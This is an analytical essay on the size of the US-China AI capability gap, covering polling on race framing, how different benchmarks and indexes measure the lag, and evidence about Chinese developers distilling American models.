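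The harm avoided by slowing down has to be measured as the fall in total risk from all developers, because a less careful follower may take the lead and cause the catastrophe that the leader slowed down to prevent. The leader can also usually choose a short delay instead of a long one or none. If its lead is long, the first months of delay add little to the chance of losing it, so a short delay can be worthwhile when a long one is not.

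The gap is the easiest quantity in this comparison to measure, which is probably why it gets so much attention. People have to guess how much harm a delay would prevent and how bad losing the lead would be, and their guesses differ far more than estimates of the gap do.

### Race framing and support for regulation

Politicians who oppose AI rules often argue that the rules would help China win, and hope this will persuade voters. A good test of whether it does would randomly assign people to read about the race or about something else, then ask them about regulation. The closest experiment, by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, asked instead about military spending and cooperation with China. It appears in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a January 2019 report on American attitudes to AI.

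All their respondents read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. A control group then answered the survey questions immediately, while the others first read one of three short news articles. One urged the United States to invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China. The other two warned that an arms race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war, one quoting Elon Musk and the other quoting Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people. The questions asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI, even if that made the race worse, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some advantages.

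The article about staying ahead of China changed little. The Musk article reduced agreement with military investment by 27 percent, but the Hawking article, with a similar warning, had no clear effect, so the Musk result may not be reliable. The control group had also read about an arms race, so the experiment tested the effect of adding further messages to the race framing, not the effect of the framing itself. Many respondents saw no conflict between the two policies, and answers to the two questions were almost uncorrelated (−0.05).

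In an undated poll by America's New Majority Project, 66 percent of respondents at first preferred policies that limit rapid AI development, and 19 percent preferred policies that allow it. After they considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, the figures were 50 and 33 percent. The poll had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of the China threat from the effect of hearing the question again after hints about what the pollster had in mind.

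A 16-point drop is large, but pollsters can produce one of that size without mentioning China. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an AI Policy Institute survey of 1,007 likely voters, found that 57 percent supported a ban on local data centres when the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific rules. Support was only 38 percent when the alternative came with safety rules.

Other pollsters asked about the trade-off directly. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that a majority of the 2,702 registered voters Change Research surveyed in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even if that might give China the lead. The company had found similar results in March 2025, when most voters also wanted to keep the American lead and slow China's AI development.

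Slowing down is less popular than regulation. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico poll from September 2026 in which 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Yet respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce that risk. Many people may think companies can follow stricter rules without losing much time. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that October that 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast when the question did not mention falling behind. Slightly fewer than half thought it highly important for the government to compete with China.

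People can want both American leadership in AI and oversight of it. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72 percent of 2,000 adults rated the importance of American leadership at six or more out of ten. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports that 78 percent in the same survey gave at least a six to monitoring the most capable systems. At least half must therefore have rated both at six or more. People who worried more about Chinese leadership were more likely to trust the US government or private firms to manage advanced AI, but no more likely to say that it needed no oversight.

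Legislators may react differently from voters. *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* reports a preregistered field experiment in which researchers worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. In both parties, offices engaged as much with arguments about economic competitiveness as with arguments about ethical harm, according to LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024). But engaging with an email doesn't show that a legislator would vote for a law, and economic competitiveness is a milder theme than losing a race to China.

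Talk of a race probably weakens support for limits on AI, though most voters still want rules. The effect may be stronger among Republicans. In a Pew Research Center (2026) survey, 54 percent of Republicans said that being the AI leader is important, compared with 34 percent of Democrats. Voters' impressions of which country is ahead may also depend little on measurements. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, 46 percent rated American AI research above average or the best in the world, while 52 percent rated Chinese research that highly.

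Better evidence could narrow the disagreement on several questions of fact, though it won't settle how much a country should value its lead. How large is the gap, and why do the measures disagree? How much of China's progress depends on American models? Can rules based on training compute still slow developers down as the compute needed for a given capability falls? What happens when governments act on an estimate of a rival's strength that may be wrong?

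## How large the gap is and why the measures disagree

Stanford HAI claimed that the gap had "effectively closed", while CAISI found a lag of eight months and Epoch AI an average lag of seven. The three organisations used different models and different dates, and each had its own way of turning test results into a gap. Those choices explain most of the disagreement.

### What 39 Arena points mean

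Stanford HAI got its figure of 2.7 percent by dividing the 39-point difference between the top American and Chinese models on Arena by the Chinese model's rating of 1,464. That percentage is meaningless, because zero on an Elo scale is arbitrary. Arena could add 1,000 points to every rating without changing any prediction, and the gap would become 1.6 percent. Subtracting 1,000 points instead would make it 8.4 percent.

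If the difference between two ratings is *d* points, the share of votes that the higher-rated model should win is:

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A 39-point lead corresponds to an expected win rate of about 56 percent, so the American lead was small by this measure. OpenAI's best model was itself 22 points behind Anthropic's, and OpenAI is not generally considered far behind.

A model with a small lead in votes can have a much larger lead in ability. When visitors ask for something that both models do well, they vote according to taste. Developers can also tune a model to do well on Arena. Stanford HAI cites Singh and colleagues, who argue that companies can test several versions of a model privately, and that training on Arena-style data improves results on tests derived from Arena. In 2025, critics accused Meta of using specialised variants of Llama 4 to raise its ranking, but Meta disputed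 this.

Stanford HAI also wrote that DeepSeek briefly surpassed the top American systems in February 2025, but the scores HAI gives for that month put DeepSeek's R1 model five points behind. State of AI, the website of an annual industry report, noted in 2026 that Chinese models had reached Arena's top five but not first place.

### From points to months

Epoch AI's index has no natural zero either. Its scale is set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so Epoch AI converts the gap into months. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model available and counts back to the last time the best American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. The longest lag was 14 months, in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4. The newest models in this analysis date from December 2025, so the seven-month average leaves out everything Chinese developers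 released in 2026.

Epoch AI averages the lag over every day, including the waits between Chinese releases. The lag grows by a day each day until a better Chinese model comes out, and then it drops. Kimi K3 was 5.3 months behind its nearest American equivalent on the day of its release in July. By mid-August it was 6.2 months behind, although neither country's top score had changed. News reports usually compare models on the day of a Chinese release, when the gap is at its smallest.

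Another method divides the gap in points by the leader's rate of progress, which Epoch AI puts at 14 points a year. The table shows the results of both methods for four Chinese models on the day each came out, using Epoch AI's scores. The match for each model is the best earlier American record-holder that it beat or came within a point of.

| Chinese model | Points behind the best US model | Months since its US match came out | Points divided by 14 a year, in months |
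|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | 3.0 | 4.3 (o1-mini) | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | 12.5 | 8.5 (GPT-5) | 10.7 |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 10.5 | 8.3 (GPT-5 Pro) | 9.0 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 5.2 | 5.3 (GPT-5.3 Codex) | 4.4 |

The two methods differ by about two months for R1 and V4 Pro because division assumes steady progress, while scores actually jump when new models come out. The day before V4 Pro came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which raised the top score by three points. If DeepSeek had released V4 Pro two days earlier, division would have given a lag of 8.0 months instead of 10.7. The matched lag would hardly have changed, because GPT-5's release date would have been the same.

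K3's lag in months also depends on which rate of improvement one divides by. Models without step-by-step reasoning gained six points a year, and at that rate K3's deficit would amount to ten months.

Matching has its own weakness, because the result depends on when two models count as equal. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. This only approximates the gap between the countries, though nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. Epoch AI re-estimated the scores many times from resampled test results, and counted an open model as level with an older closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the re-estimates. That standard is lenient, and requiring a higher score outright would have given a lag of six months. The same data give a lag of almost seven months if the average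 gap of eight points is converted to time at 14 points a year.

The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI gives K3's score of 157.3 a 90 percent interval from 154.7 to 159.7. On its trend line, the American frontier reached the lower figure in early December 2025 and the upper one in mid-April 2026, so K3's lag could be from about three to seven months. A reported drop in the gap from five months to four is well within that margin of error.

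### CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4

CAISI calculates the probability *p* that a model solves a task as:

*p* = σ(*θ* − *δ*)

Here *θ* is the model's ability and *δ* is the task's difficulty. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) converts the difference *θ* − *δ* into a probability of success, so a model succeeds half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI reports ability on an Elo-like scale, on which a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by ten.

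GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800. A 460-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10^(460/400), or about 14. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are about 14 to 1, so GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 percent of the time.

Much of the difference between this and the 56 percent on Arena is due to timing. GPT-5.5 came out in late April, after Stanford HAI had made its comparison. The leader on Arena in March was Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 999 on CAISI's scale. Its 199-point lead over V4 Pro implies a success rate of 76 percent on the same task. Stanford HAI also used a different Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview. The rest of the difference is presumably because Arena scores are based on votes and CAISI's on solved tasks.

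CAISI and Epoch AI both matched V4 Pro with GPT-5, even though CAISI uses private tests and Epoch AI's index relies on public scores.

The size of the gap also depends on which Chinese model is compared. Epoch AI scored Kimi K2.6 almost two points higher than V4 Pro, which was released four days later. Kimi K2.6 matched GPT-5 Pro, which was then little more than six months old.

### Tests that no longer separate models

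The size of the gap depends heavily on how hard the test is. These are some of CAISI's scores for GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | V4 Pro | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (competition mathematics) | 96% | 96% | 0 |
| GPQA Diamond (doctoral-level science) | 96% | 90% | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 81% | 74% | 7 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 79% | 46% | 33 |
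| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78% | 44% | 34 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking exercises) | 71% | 32% | 39 |

CAISI's formula explains the pattern. With 14 times the odds of success, GPT-5.5 would solve about 99 percent of tasks that V4 Pro solves 90 percent of the time, a lead of only nine points. On tasks that V4 Pro solves 10 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 would solve 61 percent, a lead of 51 points. An easy test makes the gap look small because the leader has little room to score higher.

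But the formula exaggerates the differences on whole benchmarks. On ARC-AGI-2, GPT-5.5's odds were only about four times V4 Pro's, partly because a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks, and averaging over them reduces the ratio. CAISI also assumes that a single number describes a model's ability in everything from mathematics to hacking, which can't be quite true. The 93 percent is therefore an estimate for one kind of task, not for work in general.

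Saturation affected earlier comparisons too. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the model scored half a point below GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, but 33 points below it on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 scored 91 percent on GPQA Diamond and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 93, a difference within the margin of error. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42 and Mythos Preview scored 80.

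Faulty questions make saturation worse, because even a perfect model loses marks when the official answer is wrong. Stanford HAI cites a review of nine popular benchmarks that found between 2 and 42 percent of questions invalid, depending on the benchmark. On a test with many such questions, the best models may become hard to tell apart at scores well below 100 percent.

### Benchmark selection

On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were roughly two months old. CAISI reproduced the company's result on GPQA Diamond and did not accuse it of misreporting, but V4 Pro did worse on several tests that DeepSeek's report left out. The choice of tests alone changed the estimated lag from two months to eight.

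Moonshot published 35 benchmark results for Kimi K3. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the newsletter writer scaling01 (2026) counted 30 wins for K3 over Opus 4.8, 19 over GPT-5.6 Sol and 12 over Fable 5. But 24 of the 35 benchmarks tested vision or work as an agent. None tested hacking, biology or long documents, and few tested serious mathematics. The results support Moonshot's claim to be near the frontier in coding, but they are much weaker evidence of general ability.

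The size of the gap also depends on which independent index is used. scaling01 put K3's lag at 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch AI's. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58 percent of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, which are strengths of recent Chinese models. Someone choosing a model for office software may reasonably care most about those tasks, but Epoch AI's broader mix is a better guide to national capability.

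CAISI also has to decide how much each test counts, and in its evaluation of V4 Pro it gave five subjects equal weight. ARC-AGI-2 was the only abstract reasoning test it ran, so that test counted as much as three mathematics tests combined. By July, CAISI had dropped ARC-AGI-2 and added a test of building cyberattacks. It rated GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, a model about six months older. The fall in the estimated gap from eight months to six may partly reflect the change of tests.

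### Contamination and test settings

If a model has seen test questions during training, which is called contamination, its score partly measures memory. Private tests reduce this risk, and Epoch AI notes evidence that open-weight models do worse on them than closed models do. Epoch AI suggests that developers of open models may work harder to raise their scores on public benchmarks. Distillation could also raise scores on familiar kinds of task.

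DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 74 percent on SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming test, and 44 percent on PortBench, a private one. The drop is not good evidence that DeepSeek trained on the public test, because GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar overall ability, scored 73 and 41 percent. PortBench seems to be much harder for any model at this level. To detect this kind of contamination, testers would need new questions of the same kind and difficulty as the public ones.

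Scores also depend on how a test is run. Many models can reason for longer before they answer, which usually raises their scores but costs more. CAISI ran V4 Pro and the American models at their highest or near-highest settings, which suits a comparison of what each can do at its best. It also limited how many tokens a model could use on each task. CAISI's scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of this limit and differences in the instructions and software around the model.

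The wording of a prompt can change a model's score by more than the gap between countries. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics using a prompt from Z.ai, and scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. The leading models all scored within four points of each other on those tests. Without the prompt, CAISI would have found an American lead in mathematics instead of almost none.

### Objections to CAISI's tests

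Critics have two good reasons to distrust CAISI's results. Outsiders can't rerun PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, and V4 Pro did much worse on it than on most of the tests DeepSeek chose. CAISI is also part of a government that wants to be ahead, and it describes its work as part of an effort to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". The commerce secretary used CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation to declare American dominance.

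CAISI responds that it fixed its benchmarks in advance and did not select them by their results. This would prevent it from dropping tests on which V4 Pro did well, but it could still have chosen the kinds of test on which American models usually do best.

Tests that CAISI has made public or doesn't control offer better reassurance. The widest difference between GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro was on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which CAISI developed but made public, although it estimated V4 Pro's score from a subset of the tasks. On ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, GPT-5.5 scored 41 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent. Epoch AI's scores put GLM-5.2 about eight months behind, two months more than CAISI's estimate. If CAISI were tilting its results toward an American lead, one would expect its estimate of the lag to be longer than Epoch AI's.

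The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) provides another check on the gap in hacking ability. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. CAISI found the same match in its own hacking tests. On longer simulated attacks, AISI found GLM-5.2 closer to Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI works closely with CAISI, so its results are not fully independent, but it used its own tasks.

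UK AISI and CAISI's joint test of Kimi K3 in July is good evidence of an American lead in hacking, but it can't show how far behind K3 was in general. The institutes called the assessment preliminary and estimated K3's overall hacking ability from a single benchmark, so the margin of error was wide. K3 did better than GLM-5.2.

Even when the lag is short, the difference in ability can be large. GLM-5.2 matched the best American models from February on AISI's short hacking tasks, but in April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest advances AISI had seen since it began testing. The institute warned that its four-to-seven-month estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat those advances as quickly.

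### Models that companies have not released

Public comparisons leave out models that companies haven't released. If American developers hold their models back longer than Chinese developers do, China's lag looks shorter than it is. Equal delays, such as three months in both countries, wouldn't change the measured lag.

Mythos Preview gives some idea of the size of the effect. According to scaling01, Anthropic's employees had access to a version of it from 24 February 2026, and the company announced it in April without a general release. From figures on Anthropic's scale, scaling01 estimated that the model would score about 161 on Epoch AI's index. The first public model at that level was GPT-5.5 Pro, released on 23 April. Going by public releases, the US therefore reached that level about two months later than it actually did. If a Chinese company reached the same level and released its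 model at once, its measured lag would be about two months too short.

The effect on K3's measured lag is small, because K3 scored well below Mythos Preview and matched GPT-5.3 Codex, which came out in early February. OpenAI presumably had that model for some time before releasing it, but so did Moonshot with K3. Chinese rules that require a security assessment before a public launch may lengthen the delay in China. Nobody outside the companies can compare these delays precisely.

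Unreleased models have more effect on the gap in points, especially in hacking. CAISI had access to Mythos Preview and found that it scored 57 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 41 percent for GPT-5.5. A comparison of public models would not have shown that advance.

How much time the United States has depends on when China will reach today's American frontier. The lag is usually measured backwards, as the time since American models were at the level Chinese models have reached now. The two periods are equal only if China takes as long as the United States did to get from that level to today's frontier. scaling01 projected that Chinese models would reach Mythos Preview's level in March 2027, 11 months after its announcement, with a range of about nine to 14 months. That estimate is probably somewhat too long, because it used a preliminary score for K3 almost two points below the one Epoch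 AI later published.

### The autumn readings, and what holds across measures

The autumn estimates are harder to check than those from the summer. China Daily reported Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of a 3 percent gap without explaining which scores it compares. If they are Elo-style ratings, the percentage is as arbitrary as Stanford HAI's. If they are shares of tasks solved, the percentage depends on how many of the tests are saturated. The same article gives Zhang Yaqin's estimate of two to three months, also without a method. It also quotes Yu Xiaohui, the former head of a Chinese government research academy, on weaknesses in more demanding reasoning and tool use, which is broadly the pattern CAISI found.

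ABC News reported that K3 had fallen from third place to ninth by mid-September. That drop doesn't measure how far behind K3 is, because a model falls six places whether the six new models that pass it are slightly better or much better.

The direction of change is less clear than talk of a steadily closing gap suggests. The following scores from Epoch AI compare the best model of each country on four dates:

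| Date | Best US model | Best Chinese model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | o1, 142.7 | DeepSeek R1, 139.7 | 3.0 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 155.1 | DeepSeek V3.2, 146.5 | 8.6 |
| 24 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.7 | Kimi K2.6, 151.0 | 10.7 |
| 16 July 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | Kimi K3, 157.3 | 5.2 |

On Epoch AI's index, the gap more than tripled in the 15 months after R1 and then halved in three months, so Chinese models' gains in the summer of 2026 recovered only part of the ground they had lost. The gap in Arena ratings also widened after R1, from five points in February 2025 to 39 in March 2026. In hacking, AISI found that open-weight models lagged by six to ten months through most of 2025 and by four to seven months in mid-2026. Bloomberg Intelligence's "record low" may be accurate for its own series, but it does not hold on Epoch AI's index.

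The gap is clearly smaller than it was in May 2024, when it was 14 months. American models still led on every broad measure in the summer of 2026, and their lead was largest in hacking and on hard, unfamiliar tasks. In general ability, the Chinese models that attracted the most attention in 2026 were about four to nine months behind when they came out. Dividing V4 Pro's deficit by the trend raises the top of that range to nearly 11 months. Estimates of a few weeks come from narrower indexes or from comparisons made on the day of a release. The gap appears to have closed only on tests that are too easy to detect one.

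## What distillation does to the meaning of a small gap

A Chinese model that trails the best American one by six months may owe part of its ability to distillation from American models. If so, its score reflects what its developer can do while American companies keep releasing better models to learn from, and the developer may be able to do less alone. There is much better public evidence about how much distillation takes place than about how much it improves the models.

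### How a model learns from a stronger one

In distillation, a developer has a stronger model, the teacher, work through a large set of questions or tasks, preferably writing out its reasoning. The developer discards the bad answers and trains a weaker model, the student, to predict the rest token by token, a method called supervised fine-tuning. The student learns to imitate how the teacher works through a problem without receiving the teacher's weights.

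Distillation once meant training a student model to match the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next token. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the American open model Olmo 3, explained in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that companies selling access to closed models don't reveal those probabilities. People now use the term for training on text that another model wrote. It is an ordinary technique that American companies use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. They object to competitors doing it covertly and on a huge scale.

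*The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a small open-weight model, Llama-3.2-3B, on worked answers from three commercial models. Before this training, the small model solved under 1 percent of the problems in GSM8K, a test of school-level math. Training on questions and final answers alone raised its score to 3 percent, and training on worked answers raised it to between 52 and 55 percent. On MATH, a harder test, it scored 11 percent after training on final answers alone and between 12 and 16 percent after training on worked answers. The commercial models' reasoning therefore added about 50 percentage points on GSM8K and one to five on MATH.

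Larger students keep more of their teacher's ability. DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen models, and Epoch AI compared the results. R1 scored 97 percent on MATH and 80 percent on AIME, a harder mathematics competition. A student with 32 billion parameters scored 94 and 73 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 84 and 29 percent. The smallest student looked fairly close to R1 on MATH, where it trailed by 13 points, but it trailed by 51 points on AIME.

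Distillation can't replace pretraining, which produces the base model. A company can add teacher-written text to the pretraining data, but it still needs the chips to pretrain. Distillation also can't replace large-scale reinforcement learning, because the student model has to learn from its own attempts at tasks. Lambert notes that generating these attempts takes most of the computing power.

Beren (2026) argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that distilled answers mainly give reinforcement learning a better starting point. A model that never solves a task earns no rewards to learn from, and a few good examples get it past that stage. DeepSeek trained a version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, with no example reasoning, which showed that even this help is optional, though training was less efficient without it. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI company that distils other models.

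Besides supplying answers, a teacher can help with reinforcement learning by grading the student's attempts or writing new tasks for it to practise on. Beren considers a lack of varied, robust practice environments a more serious bottleneck than the starting point, and Lambert thinks good prompts are often the hardest part of fine-tuning to get. A teacher that writes useful tasks would help with both problems, so the need for reinforcement learning doesn't by itself make distillation unimportant.

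### The allegations and their evidence

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models around the release of R1. In a February 2026 letter to American lawmakers, OpenAI accused China of "appropriating and repackaging American innovation", Newsday reported. The accusation comes from a competitor and outsiders can check little of it, so it is weak evidence without the more detailed figures that Anthropic published.

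Anthropic published its first figures that month in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 accounts, which it called fraudulent. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) lists the larger counts that Anthropic published in September. The totals cover different periods, so they can't be used to rank the companies.

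| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure listed |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Alibaba | none | over 151 million, May to July |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | none | over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | none | over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |

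This is good evidence that large campaigns took place, even though Anthropic has a commercial interest and outsiders can't inspect its logs. Anthropic wrote that data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that the timing of MiniMax's campaign matched the company's product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved almost half its traffic to it within 24 hours, but this is weaker evidence because ordinary customers also switch to new models quickly.

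The counts are much weaker evidence of how far Claude's answers improved the Chinese models. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated that the February campaigns produced 150 to 400 billion tokens. Olmo 3's developers used about 20 billion tokens for fine-tuning, so he thought the campaigns' total could meaningfully improve a model. But he considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. That judgement applies to the models DeepSeek was building at the time. In July, DeepSeek's traffic over two weeks was about 80 times as large.

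On Lambert's assumption, Alibaba's exchanges would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, at least 75 times what Olmo 3 used. But many of the exchanges may have been short, or Alibaba may have used only a small part of them. Anthropic's count was also much lower in June, when it told senators about 28.8 million exchanges by Alibaba between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba illicitly distilled its models*. Either the traffic rose enormously in July or Anthropic found much more when it looked again.

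In a White House memorandum of 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that the government had information about industrial-scale campaigns, principally from China, but he gave little public evidence. He also conceded, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), that the foreign companies can't reproduce the full capabilities of American models. ASIS International reported his view that their products can appear comparable on select benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. If he is right, benchmark scores overstate what distilled models can do.

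In July, Kratsios wrote that "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop Kimi K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). He did not publish the information, and the dates make a large effect on K3 unlikely. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and then withdrew it for 19 days, so the public had access to it for less than four weeks before K3 appeared. Lambert concluded in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that Fable, as a teacher, probably had no impact on K3.

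A weaker version of the charge is more plausible. Moonshot could have learned from older Claude models, which it had used heavily since at least the winter, and Anthropic's counts support this. Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, mentions one distillation case involving a model of the Fable or Mythos class. So someone was trying to distil Anthropic's best models, but that doesn't show that their answers reached K3.

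On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of running distillation campaigns. They described distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, CyberScoop reported. The backing of three agencies makes it more credible that the campaigns happened. But the agencies inferred the importance of distillation from the scale of the campaigns, and a company may collect far more answers than it can use.

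Some of the most widely shared evidence of distillation is the weakest. The AI Daily Brief described how a user found that K3 briefly identified itself as Claude when asked about the weather in New York. Lambert thinks such slips come from fine-tuning on Claude's answers, but they could also come from pretraining, because text written by Claude is common on the web and a model can absorb it without anyone having queried Claude to train that model. Even a slip that did come from distillation wouldn't show how much the model had gained from it.

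### Chinese replies and original work

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied publicly to Anthropic's February charges when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. China's embassy responded to later charges, calling the April memorandum "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*.

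The fullest reply is *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), which the Chinese Ministry of Commerce published on 27 July. The ministry said the accusers had no actual evidence and ignored how soon Chinese models had followed American ones. A short interval counts against K3 having been distilled from Fable, but not against the charge that Moonshot distilled older models. A developer that copies well would also follow quickly.

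The ministry added that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. At least one, Thinking Machines, did so openly and lawfully. It pretrained its Inkling model independently but began fine-tuning it with data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. A company can therefore learn from another company's model and still do serious work of its own.

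Chinese developers have also published methods that nobody could get by collecting Claude's answers. DeepSeek designed a much more compute-efficient form of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates the tokens in a text to each other. It also developed GRPO, the reinforcement learning method behind R1. With K3, Moonshot released a technical report and parts of the software it uses to run the model and its agents. Moonshot claims that the new design gets 2.5 times as much intelligence from the same compute, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. Other developers can examine the design and use it.

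Lambert thinks Chinese companies have excellent infrastructure for reinforcement learning, and that distillation matters less as that stage contributes more to the final model. Beren goes further and thinks losing access to American models would not slow Chinese companies massively. He thinks they distil because it is cheaper than paying experts to write answers, as American companies do on a large scale, and that China has plenty of experts to hire. Both men work with open or distilled models and would lose from a crackdown, but their technical arguments don't depend on that.

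### How much distillation adds

Epoch AI made the most explicit attempt to quantify the benefit. One of its examples was OpenAI's "mini" models, which are probably several times smaller than the models OpenAI distilled them from. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time. The 39-point American lead on Arena that Stanford HAI reported implies the same rate. A gap of that size in votes can therefore separate a model from a much smaller one distilled from it. The mini models do considerably worse on some other tests, especially those that require a lot of knowledge.

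From this and similar evidence, Epoch AI guessed, with low confidence, that distillation lets a company approach the frontier with several times less compute, but not ten times less. The reduction is larger for narrow skills. Distilling R1 appeared to cut the pretraining compute needed for MATH by a factor of a hundred or more, but for GPQA, the science test, by only a factor of several.

If efficiency improves fourfold each year, as Amodei guesses, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute would be about 20 months behind. If distillation reduced the compute it needed to a quarter, that would cut the lag by a year, to about eight months, which is close to what Epoch AI and CAISI measured.

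The match is suggestive, but other explanations fit equally well. Chinese companies also rented restricted American chips abroad, so their real disadvantage in compute may have been smaller. Amodei's rate is a guess, and a saving on one kind of training doesn't apply to a company's whole budget. Lambert doubts that anyone could easily measure the effect of distillation in months.

Laboratory studies disagree on whether distilled models do worse on unfamiliar tasks. *KARL* (2026) compared two models that search collections of documents, one distilled from the worked answers of two specialist models and the other trained by reinforcement learning. When each model made several attempts at a question in parallel, the distilled model's score rose from 69.1 to 75.3 on familiar kinds of task, but only from 59.4 to 59.6 on unfamiliar ones. The model trained by reinforcement learning improved on both.

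Several earlier studies had also found that fine-tuning on examples generalises poorly and can make a model worse at tasks outside its training. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) disputes this and shows that, with suitable data, ordinary fine-tuning can generalise about as well as reinforcement learning, or better. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion when there is enough data from an appropriate source. Brittleness is therefore more a risk of poor or scarce examples than an unavoidable result of distillation. The big Chinese companies have plenty of examples and add reinforcement learning afterwards, so the result from *KARL* may not apply to them.

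Kimi K3's weakness at hacking looks like real-world evidence that a distilled model's strengths depend on what its teacher's answers covered. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would see few examples of that skill. The British and American testers switched such safeguards off for the American models, which revealed abilities that distillers could hardly have copied.

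DeepSeek V4 Pro is a problem for this explanation. By Anthropic's February count, DeepSeek had barely used Claude, yet V4 Pro's largest gap with GPT-5.5 was also on hacking exercises. It was almost as far behind on abstract reasoning, which safeguards don't block. DeepSeek may have learned from other American models, as the US agencies allege. But a model built with less compute would also do worst on the hardest tests, whether or not its developer had distilled anything. V4 Pro's drop on CAISI's private programming test doesn't help distinguish the effects of distillation from those of having less compute, because GPT-5.4 mini dropped just as much and OpenAI's mini models are also distilled.

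Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suspected that K3's brittleness came from "benchmaxxing", or tuning a model to popular tests at the expense of general ability (*Import AI 465*). Benchmaxxing is a third possible cause, and it doesn't require a teacher model.

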